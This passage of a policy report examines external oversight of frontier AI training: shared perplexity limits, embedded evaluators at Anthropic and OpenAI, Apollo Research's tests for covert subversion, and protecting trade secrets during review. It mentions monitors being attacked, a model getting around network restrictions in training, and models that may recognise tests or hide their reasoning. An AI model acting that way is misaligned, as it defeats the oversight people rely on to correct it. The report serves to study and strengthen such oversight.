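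The same people could read a safety case before a run, but they couldn't check all of it then. The containment claims are the easiest to check early, because the machines already exist and outsiders can attack them. To check claims about what the model will learn, reviewers would need snapshots from the run. It would therefore be reasonable for outside security experts to approve the environment before training starts, and for other reviewers to examine the model's behaviour at agreed points during the run. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let some outside assessors work within the company, which would make this easier.

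### A shared limit on capability

Companies could avoid losing ground to rivals by stopping together. Siddiqui reported that Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause by OpenAI and rival laboratories at a company meeting in September, though agreement looked difficult. OpenAI then proposed that all the leading developers stop at the same level of capability until they had better safeguards.

In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the suggested measure is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gave the correct word fragments, or tokens, the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its log-perplexity is:

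−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting major new abilities to appear at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70. That range corresponds to typical probabilities of 49.7% to 50.7%, so a very small improvement in prediction could matter a great deal. Pachocki does not know what the new abilities will be. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring models, such as a successor to reading their chain of thought.

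Developers can usually forecast a model's perplexity from smaller runs much better than they can forecast a dangerous ability. This is an advantage for prior review, because they could often tell in advance whether a planned run would cross a perplexity limit. Unlike a compute threshold, perplexity also reflects improvements in efficiency.

Comparing companies is harder because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with the logarithms adding up to 900 for each. If one company's software divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,800, the first model scores 0.69 and the second scores 0.50, which makes the second appear far past the limit. Davidmanheim notes that a naive comparison would count against Anthropic for this reason, and OpenAI employees quickly replied that adjusting for it was not hard. Dividing by the number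 of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, as long as everyone used the same text.

The bigger weakness is that perplexity measures only pre-training. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, on OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity although they came almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from RL and other later training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that ability among open models with the same perplexity still rose 52% as fast as at the open frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies would move money and staff from pre-training to RL.

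A limit that covered only pre-training would also not have addressed the incidents that led OpenAI to pause. Pachocki does propose combining perplexity with other measurements. A limit for RL runs would need at least one of these, such as the cyber tests in the pre-registered plan described earlier.

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a broader version of the proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved, and that developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI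 proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify the first threshold or what a company would have to do to pass it.

Those details would determine whether the limit binds anyone. If each developer judges for itself whether it has reached the milestone, the shared rule will be as circular as OpenAI's Critical standard, and developers will be more tempted to cheat, because the first company to pass the milestone gains an advantage over those still waiting. The leading companies have agreed to develop common safety standards under an accord with the White House, and they could use that process to settle the question. An independent party would also have to measure each model's perplexity on text that no developer had seen. Otherwise, a company that trained on the test passages would get a misleadingly low score, and one that wanted to avoid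 reaching the limit could deliberately make its model predict them badly.

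## Observation by outside evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026, a few outsiders began to assess AI companies from the inside. An embedded evaluator can use a developer's systems, read its documents and talk to its staff much as an employee can, and usually works in its offices. Earlier outside testing was mostly remote. Since GPT-4, for example, OpenAI has let outside groups test early snapshots of its models before release. Those groups could learn a lot about a model by questioning it over the internet, but much less about what work the company gave it internally, which company networks it could reach, and who read the alerts when it misbehaved.

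*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that some of this is very hard to check remotely. A company could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test, but it changes the real ones so often that the copy would soon be out of date. An evaluator in the building can question the engineers who run the monitoring and notice when their practice differs from the documents. Evaluators who work on the company's machines also keep fewer of its secrets on their own, where attackers could steal them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in March and probed its systems for internal data in May, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

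Embedded evaluators mostly watch work that has already started, so they are not strictly prior reviewers. But developers plan new training runs while others are still going, and what evaluators find in one run can change the plan for the next. If evaluators notice in May that a grader rewards a model for hiding its mistakes, the company can replace the grader before a run in June. To be prior reviewers of the June run, they would also need to see its plan and have time to comment before it starts.

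### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

The first embedded assessment took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the systems that monitor and restrict the company's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues note that METR considered at least one of them very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which supports the case for working on site.

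Anthropic received the full 26-page report, and some METR staff received a redacted version, according to the AI news site 4o4-ai. METR said that some of the vulnerabilities had since been fixed and that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The exercise also produced examples of covert attacks, which Anthropic can use to test later versions of its monitoring.

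One skilled outsider found faults that the company's own staff had missed. The review does not show how many faults remained, because one person examined only some of the systems for a short time.

In the second engagement, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating how its agents had behaved during the Hugging Face incident. They asked staff how the company had put together the data and requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first had gaps. However, Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Because they had so much material, they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

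METR and Redwood also spent three weeks testing the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents, as it stood on and before 21 July. They found vulnerabilities in it too, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. An evaluator who stayed on could have repeated the tests after the fixes.

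### The September pledges

In September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and said that Anthropic would do so whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Assessing pipelines matters for prior review because much of the pipeline for a new model exists before the model does.

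Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the accord includes a pledge to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. This promise is weaker than Amodei's or Altman's, because a company can partner with an evaluator that never sees its internal systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that OpenAI presented its later agreements with evaluators as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

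### The terms at each company

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. METR's team can use internal tools almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors, as 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

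On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for examining models, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their internal workings.

| Term | Anthropic, October | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people from METR | Teams from four organisations, including six people from Apollo |
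| Duration | Ongoing | A first phase, in which Apollo stays for four months |
| Access | Nearly the same as the company's own risk assessors | Some of the resources its researchers use, depending on the assessment |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish, but OpenAI may request a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove certain sensitive information | OpenAI may remove confidential information, but Apollo's terms rule out doing so just because a finding is unfavourable |
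| Power to stop work | None announced | None announced |

The lack of a veto at Anthropic drew press coverage, including Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). A company with a right to redact can still remove most of what would persuade a reader, so veto and redaction rights need to be judged together.

OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's promise, but one of the planned assessments is closer to reviewing training than anything METR did in the spring. METR intends to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It will set its own priorities within that run and will be able to sample snapshots of the model, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records. If METR finds something serious, OpenAI could change the rest of this run or the next one.

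Goodfire's work may also improve training, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire does plan to publish some of what it learns.

Under an unusual rule, Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks and misunderstandings, but it could seriously restrict anyone reviewing future work, because staff may discuss a plan for weeks before anyone writes it down.

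### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. It has published the claims it will test, so readers can later check whether it answered its original question. OpenAI has agreed to provide most of the evidence in the table. The doubts are examples of what a sceptical reader might ask.

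| Claim | Relevant evidence | Possible doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data, snapshots and records of changes during training | The graders may have rewarded it in ways nobody looked for |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | OpenAI's test results and Apollo's own tests | The model may recognise a test and behave well |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | The monitors may have missed it |
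| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | The model's written reasoning, and tests of the monitors | The model may act without writing down its reasons |

A clean record in internal use is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed an attempt, so the evidence for the third claim is much weaker if the fourth fails. OpenAI's accidental grading of some models' reasoning makes the fourth claim especially important.

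All four claims concern models that already exist. Someone reviewing a training run before it begins could ask about the first and last, by checking whether the planned tasks will reward subversion and whether the model's reasoning will remain readable. Apollo intends to publish one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detectability. The first could inform the plan for a later run if it comes out in time. Apollo will also state which questions it could not assess, so the next team will know what access to ask for.

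### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle before they start.

| Question | Options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on those agents, model alignment | All three at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents | The same access as comparable employees, with reasons for any refusal |
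| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them beforehand |
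| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review occurred, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body, or a government | A senior employee, then an oversight body, and eventually governments if the others fail |

For prior review, being able to warn someone the same day matters more than being able to publish, because a run could start and finish between two quarterly reports. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators report to bodies such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but neither usually decides on individual runs. It would be better to warn a review board with the power to refuse a run. The embedded evaluators could report what they had seen and leave the unpopular decision to the board,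 which might also help them stay on good terms with the staff they depend on.

Some of the options would weaken an assessment badly. Charnock and colleagues mention that a contract could let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but withdrawing would be much like running several tests and reporting only the most favourable. Evaluators should at least be able to announce that the company withdrew.

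The arrangement also takes time on both sides. Developers have to vet evaluators, prepare equipment and make engineers available, while evaluators may have to take people off other research and testing. Standard contracts would reduce this work. Longer stays by evaluators would too, because a team that already knows the systems can start on a new question immediately.

### Conditions for independence

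The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, sets five conditions. It came out after the pledges but before either company had announced terms. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

Evaluators should be independent: AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of engagement, and able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, within a time limit. Evaluators also need protection against lawsuits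 and loss of funding if their conclusions are unflattering. They should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including frank one-to-one conversations with staff.

Some signatories work for organisations that could gain from more embedding. For example, the chief executive of Transluce signed two months before OpenAI announced its agreement with Transluce. These interests do not make the conditions wrong, and the conditions would be fairly demanding for the evaluators too.

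OpenAI does well on the second condition, since it chose four quite different organisations, but giving them "some of the same internal resources" falls short of the fifth. It is hard to say whether Goodfire meets the first. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

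Anthropic comes closer on access, but it has so far given the fullest access only to METR. Readers therefore rely heavily on METR's judgement, with few ways to find out whether another team would have reached the same view.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The Forum's letter would protect evaluators from retaliation, but the employees who talk to them may need protection too. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

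The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

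Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee may give an evaluator useful information and break a rule by doing so.

The dispute matters for embedded evaluation whoever is right. Charnock and colleagues note that staff may tell evaluators things informally that they would not put in writing, including worries they have not raised with management. They list this as a risk to a company's intellectual property, but it is also one of the main reasons to embed evaluators. An employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute involving an evaluator may prefer to say nothing. A company could reduce this fear by writing down what staff may tell embedded evaluators and promising not to punish anyone for an honest answer within those limits.

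### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR has already published results from a longer stay. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This took roughly 27 person-weeks, nine times as much as in March. Bot Mutiny reports that the team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computation, staff numbers and AI use.

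METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Faster improvement matters for prior review because reviewers' experience with the previous model goes out of date sooner.

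The public had to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic let the evaluators share their highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

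Publishing was easier in the spring pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The autumn assessment's subject probably explains part of the difference, because rivals would like to know how fast a company improves its models and what holds it back. The plan for a training run contains the same sort of information, so outside reviews of plans may look more like the autumn assessment than the spring one.

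METR's access still let it correct the company in public. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

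The numerical difference is small, but it bears on whether Anthropic had reached one of its own warning thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could make that argument better than anyone who had read only the public version.

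An earlier disagreement led to changes in Anthropic's February report. METR (2026) reviewed the same part of that report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, and said it expected the public report to change accordingly. However, there is no public example yet of an embedded evaluator's finding changing the plan for a training run.

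### Ties, small teams and revocable access

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. The essay came out before Anthropic announced its terms, but most of the objections still apply.

Gyges argues that METR and Anthropic are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks that financial auditors with similar ties would have to withdraw. Gyges also notes that METR's recent funding included $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there, funded that programme. Gyges suspects that the donors expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

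METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have provided access to and free use of their models. Gyges considers free use a form of payment because the companies sell that use. METR says it used Anthropic's contribution mostly to analyse data for the assessment. That seems reasonable, but the shared fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose could cover the cost instead.

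METR also disclosed that one member of its autumn team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Such conflicts are hard to avoid in a small field, because the people who can assess a frontier company are often the people it would like to hire. The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend would help. In the United States, for example, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they examined.

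The best evidence against capture is that METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic at least twice and has complained about redactions. This is encouraging, but it can't show which criticisms METR decided not to make.

Outside evaluation teams are also small compared with the companies they examine. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, most of whom do other work, while Anthropic employs thousands. A small team can still find important faults, as the March exercise showed, because it can choose where to look, but it can't rule out faults elsewhere. If Apollo's six people work full-time for four months, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, far more than any earlier effort, but all on one kind of risk.

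Perhaps the most serious objection is that the company can end the arrangement. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors work for the government and that a bank can't send them away. METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Midway through METR's autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and improving abilities, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a check that a company can cancel partway through an assessment will not reassure anyone who already distrusts the company.

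A company that broke a public pledge would suffer some damage to its reputation, and METR was free to report the cancellation. These protections are better than nothing but much weaker than a legal duty. Until a law requires access, it would be sensible to embed evaluators for a fixed minimum period, under a contract that requires the company to publish its reasons if it ends the arrangement early.

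### Access and evidence

Even an independent team with complete access may not know how to measure the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but a model may have learned to do well on the tests without becoming safer. Cotra therefore wants companies to make the evidence public, so that many researchers can debate what it means and use it to develop standards.

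Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the evaluators' expertise and the use of repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Evaluators with access to training transcripts may still miss rare behaviour. Claude Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of its training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. At those rates, an evaluator who read transcripts at random and always recognised such behaviour would need to read, on average, about 2,000 to find one attempt and about 10,000 to find one success.

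| Transcripts read | Chance of seeing at least one attempt | Chance of seeing at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 63% |

A team with full access that read 1,000 transcripts would see no attempts about 61% of the time, and could honestly report that. A small team could not closely read 10,000 transcripts, so it would have to use AI to search them, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, and then find out how often the AI missed something. Besides saying that the team had access to the training records, a report should state how many transcripts the team examined, how it chose them and what it could have missed.

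*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) defines auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's claims about safety and security, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have secure access to non-public information and would examine the whole organisation, including internal use of its systems and how it makes decisions about safety. The paper describes four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from audits over a limited period to continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

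The levels would help readers compare assessments that are now all called "embedded" but differ greatly, such as six days with records selected by the company and eleven weeks with internal data. But an auditor needs a clear claim to check and a standard to check it against, and Cotra is right that neither is ready for loss of control. Apollo's four claims are a good start on defining what to check. For now, embedded evaluators can more safely report a fault than declare a run safe, so they are more useful for improving a plan than for certifying one.

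Cotra's call for public evidence conflicts with the companies' wish to keep their methods from rivals, and the autumn assessment suggests that the evidence will often stay private. Anthropic could partly make up for this by giving a second organisation the same private evidence it gave METR. That organisation could then publish whether it agreed with METR, and how confident it was, without revealing anything more about Anthropic's research.

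## Tests of ways to protect intellectual property during review

The evidence that persuades an evaluator is often what a company most wants to hide, as Anthropic's redactions in the autumn showed. Companies will hesitate to show outsiders a full training plan unless they have good reason to believe that rivals and thieves won't see it. Courts, drug regulators and nuclear inspectors have handled other people's secrets for decades, mostly with contracts, locked rooms and penalties. Since 2023, several organisations have also tested technical ways to answer a reviewer's question without showing them the underlying data.

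### What companies fear losing

Trade secret law protects all four of the things that frontier developers most want to keep to themselves, but the protection has gaps.

| Secret | Why a rival would want it | Main legal protection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | To get a better model from the same chips | Trade secret law, or a patent if the company is willing to publish the method | A rival may lawfully invent the same method |
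| Data sources | To copy a costly collection | Trade secret law and contracts with suppliers | Other people often own the copyright in the data |
| Compute plans | To guess costs and release dates | Trade secret law and contracts with chip and cloud suppliers | Satellite images can reveal a data centre's power supply |
| Model weights | To have the finished model without training it | Trade secret law and laws against computer crime | A court can punish a thief but can't recall every copy |

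A developer's methods can be worth a great deal. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

Someone reviewing a plan for a model has to read about its methods, data and computation, but can't steal its weights, because they don't exist yet. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, rates how much each kind of access could help someone rebuild a model. It gives a high rating to access to training data and methods, because these are a blueprint, and a low rating to putting questions to a model. The ratings reflect the opinions of experts at a series of workshops, not data on actual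 thefts. Google supported the project.

### How careless disclosure can end a trade secret

Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and can't easily discover it, and if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. EU law is similar. Nobody registers a trade secret, so the protection depends on how the owner behaves. If an engineer emails a training plan to a reviewer who hasn't agreed to keep it confidential, the reviewer may be free to pass it on, and a rival could later argue that the company hadn't taken reasonable measures to protect it.

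In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled on secret pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Court explained that owners lose their property right in a secret if they disclose it to people who have no duty to protect it. It found that Monsanto could rely on confidentiality only for data it had submitted while the law promised it. An AI company therefore has reason to seek a written promise of confidentiality before it files a plan.

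A trade secret stays protected when a company shows it to someone who has agreed to keep it confidential, but it may lose that protection if that person leaks it. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A company can sue whoever broke the agreement, but it can't make the leaked information secret again.

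US law also protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so only to report a suspected violation of the law. An employee who reveals the same secret to a private evaluator doesn't get that protection. This is another reason to write down what staff may discuss with evaluators.

### Rivals, attackers and bad publicity

Companies use "confidential" for information that could help a rival, help an attacker, or merely embarrass the company. Asking who would gain from the disclosure is usually enough to tell these apart.

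A company may have more than one motive for keeping its training data secret. It may want to hide an expensive source from competitors, and it may also be hiding copied books from their writers. Bucknall and colleagues list protection from copyright claims among the reasons for keeping datasets private. A reviewer's promise of secrecy addresses the concern about competitors. The wish to hide copied books is no reason to keep the data from a reviewer, though the company may fear that the reviewer's notes will be used in court.

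That fear is realistic. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators agree to warn the company of any such demand and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

To keep redaction rights narrow, a company could state whether it removed each passage for commercial or security reasons. Embarrassment should never be a sufficient reason. Commercial redactions could expire after a year or two, once the method is old or widely known, and security redactions could expire when the company has fixed the weakness.

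### Levels of access

A company can limit how much intellectual property it exposes by giving reviewers only the access their task requires. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access, AL1 to AL3. The levels are designed for existing models, so the last column is only a suggestion for extending them to plans.

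| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be enough | Possible equivalent for a training plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers and basic documents | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk | A summary with dates, a range of computation and the planned tests |
| AL2 | Some internal signals, the ability to fine-tune, and substantial documents | A significant jump in ability | The full plan, minus a few methods |
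| AL3 | Weights, internal activity, training data and comprehensive documents | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result | The full plan, results from small experiments, and interviews with the team |

Reviewers generally do better work with more access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers were more effective when the company gave them deeper access. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without such access, outsiders may soon struggle to verify companies' claims about loss of control.

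But even modest access can reveal more than a company intends. An evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each word fragment may be able to work out details of its design. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a post on an AI security newsletter, describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Reviewing a plan doesn't require permission to change a model's internals, which Hurel and colleagues consider the most dangerous kind of access because an attacker could use it to insert a hidden fault.

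### Contracts, reading rooms and cooling-off periods

A confidentiality agreement should settle what the reviewer may copy, who else may see it, when the reviewer must destroy it, and how quickly each side must report a leak. Hurel and colleagues would add a security check of the evaluator beforehand and accounts that expire automatically. They leave many of the measures to the company and the evaluator jointly.

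An agreement works mostly through the threat of a lawsuit after the damage is done. That is a weak remedy against a small nonprofit, which could never pay for the loss of a method worth billions of dollars. Companies therefore also need practical limits on what reviewers can take away.

Patent cases in the federal court for northern California provide a good model for protecting intellectual property during review. Experts for one side may need to read the other side's source code. They read it on the owner's secured computers and may not take electronic copies away, and every inspection is logged. These experts often work for a direct competitor, so they pose a greater commercial threat than most AI reviewers would. A frontier developer could let a review board read its training plans in the same way.

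Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in lockable offices at the bank they are inspecting and have read-only access to its systems. Working this way takes more of the reviewers' time than reading an emailed document.

Vetting can screen out reviewers with financial conflicts or worrying ties to a competitor or a foreign government. Countries can refuse individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect industrial secrets. An AI company with an unlimited right of refusal could use it to keep out critics, so it should have to justify each refusal to someone independent on security or conflict-of-interest grounds.

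Reviewers will remember what they read even if they are carefully searched, but a cooling-off period stops them from taking that knowledge straight to a competitor. If the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, year-old methods need about 2.8 times as much computation as current ones, so a one-year wait would remove much of their value. It would do less to protect the name of an unusual data source. California, where several frontier developers are based, refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from taking a new job, so a cooling-off period there might need to be required by law, as it is for US bank examiners.

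### How drug regulators and bank examiners keep secrets

US drug companies show the FDA how they make a drug and the full results of their trials. A federal employee who leaks a trade secret can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. The FDA normally won't confirm that a company has applied to test a drug on people unless the company has made this public. Companies accept these terms because they can't sell the drug otherwise.

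Critics object that this secrecy has also hidden the FDA's own reasoning. For many years the FDA did not publish its letters rejecting drugs, so the public had to rely on the companies' announcements. In a 2015 article in the medical journal BMJ, FDA staff compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases and found that 11 had never been announced. Seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, but only one of the matching press releases mentioned this. The FDA began publishing such letters in 2025, with trade secrets removed, which suggests that it could have done so earlier.

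Bank supervision is even more secretive, since a US bank may not publish its own supervisory rating. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The public learned this from the Federal Reserve's later review. Supervisors argue that bankers speak more frankly in private and that publishing a warning could start a run on the bank.

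The argument about frankness applies to AI companies too, but the one about bank runs mostly doesn't. An AI review board could keep the training plan secret and still publish its decision, the conditions it imposed, and a general description of the risks that worried it. The board should withhold details of a security weakness until the company has fixed it.

### When the reviewer also has secrets

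Reviewers also need to keep some information from the developer. If a developer sees the questions in a safety test, it might train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected official emissions tests and lowered their emissions only while being tested.

They define the problem with sets. Let *P*₁ be what the company wants to keep private and *R*₁ what the evaluator needs from the company. Let *P*₂ be what the evaluator wants to keep private and *R*₂ what the company needs from the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when both overlaps contain something:

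*P*₁ ∩ *R*₁ ≠ ∅ and *P*₂ ∩ *R*₂ ≠ ∅

The evaluator may need to know how the company trained its model, while the company needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits. Letting the company watch is the easiest way to assure it, but doing so also shows it the test.

Most outside testing runs on the developer's computers, where the developer could record every question the evaluator asks. Some companies offer not to keep records, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. They also acknowledge that sharing methods with the developer can help. After one early outside evaluation, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their methods.

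In prior review, the reviewer might keep a list of warning signs secret. If a company knows exactly which techniques trigger a full review, it can describe its plan in different words to avoid one. The criteria for approval should be public, but the board could keep its test questions and the details of its spot checks private.

### Running code on data the reviewer cannot see

Sometimes a reviewer needs a fact about a dataset but not the dataset itself. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for this purpose, tested a simple method in 2023 with the French video site Dailymotion. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the steps.

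1. Dailymotion put its real data on a secure server and gave the researchers made-up data in the same format.
2. The researchers used the made-up data to write their code, and explained what they wanted to find out.
3. Dailymotion checked the proposal and let the code run on the real data.
4. The researchers received the answer without seeing the data.

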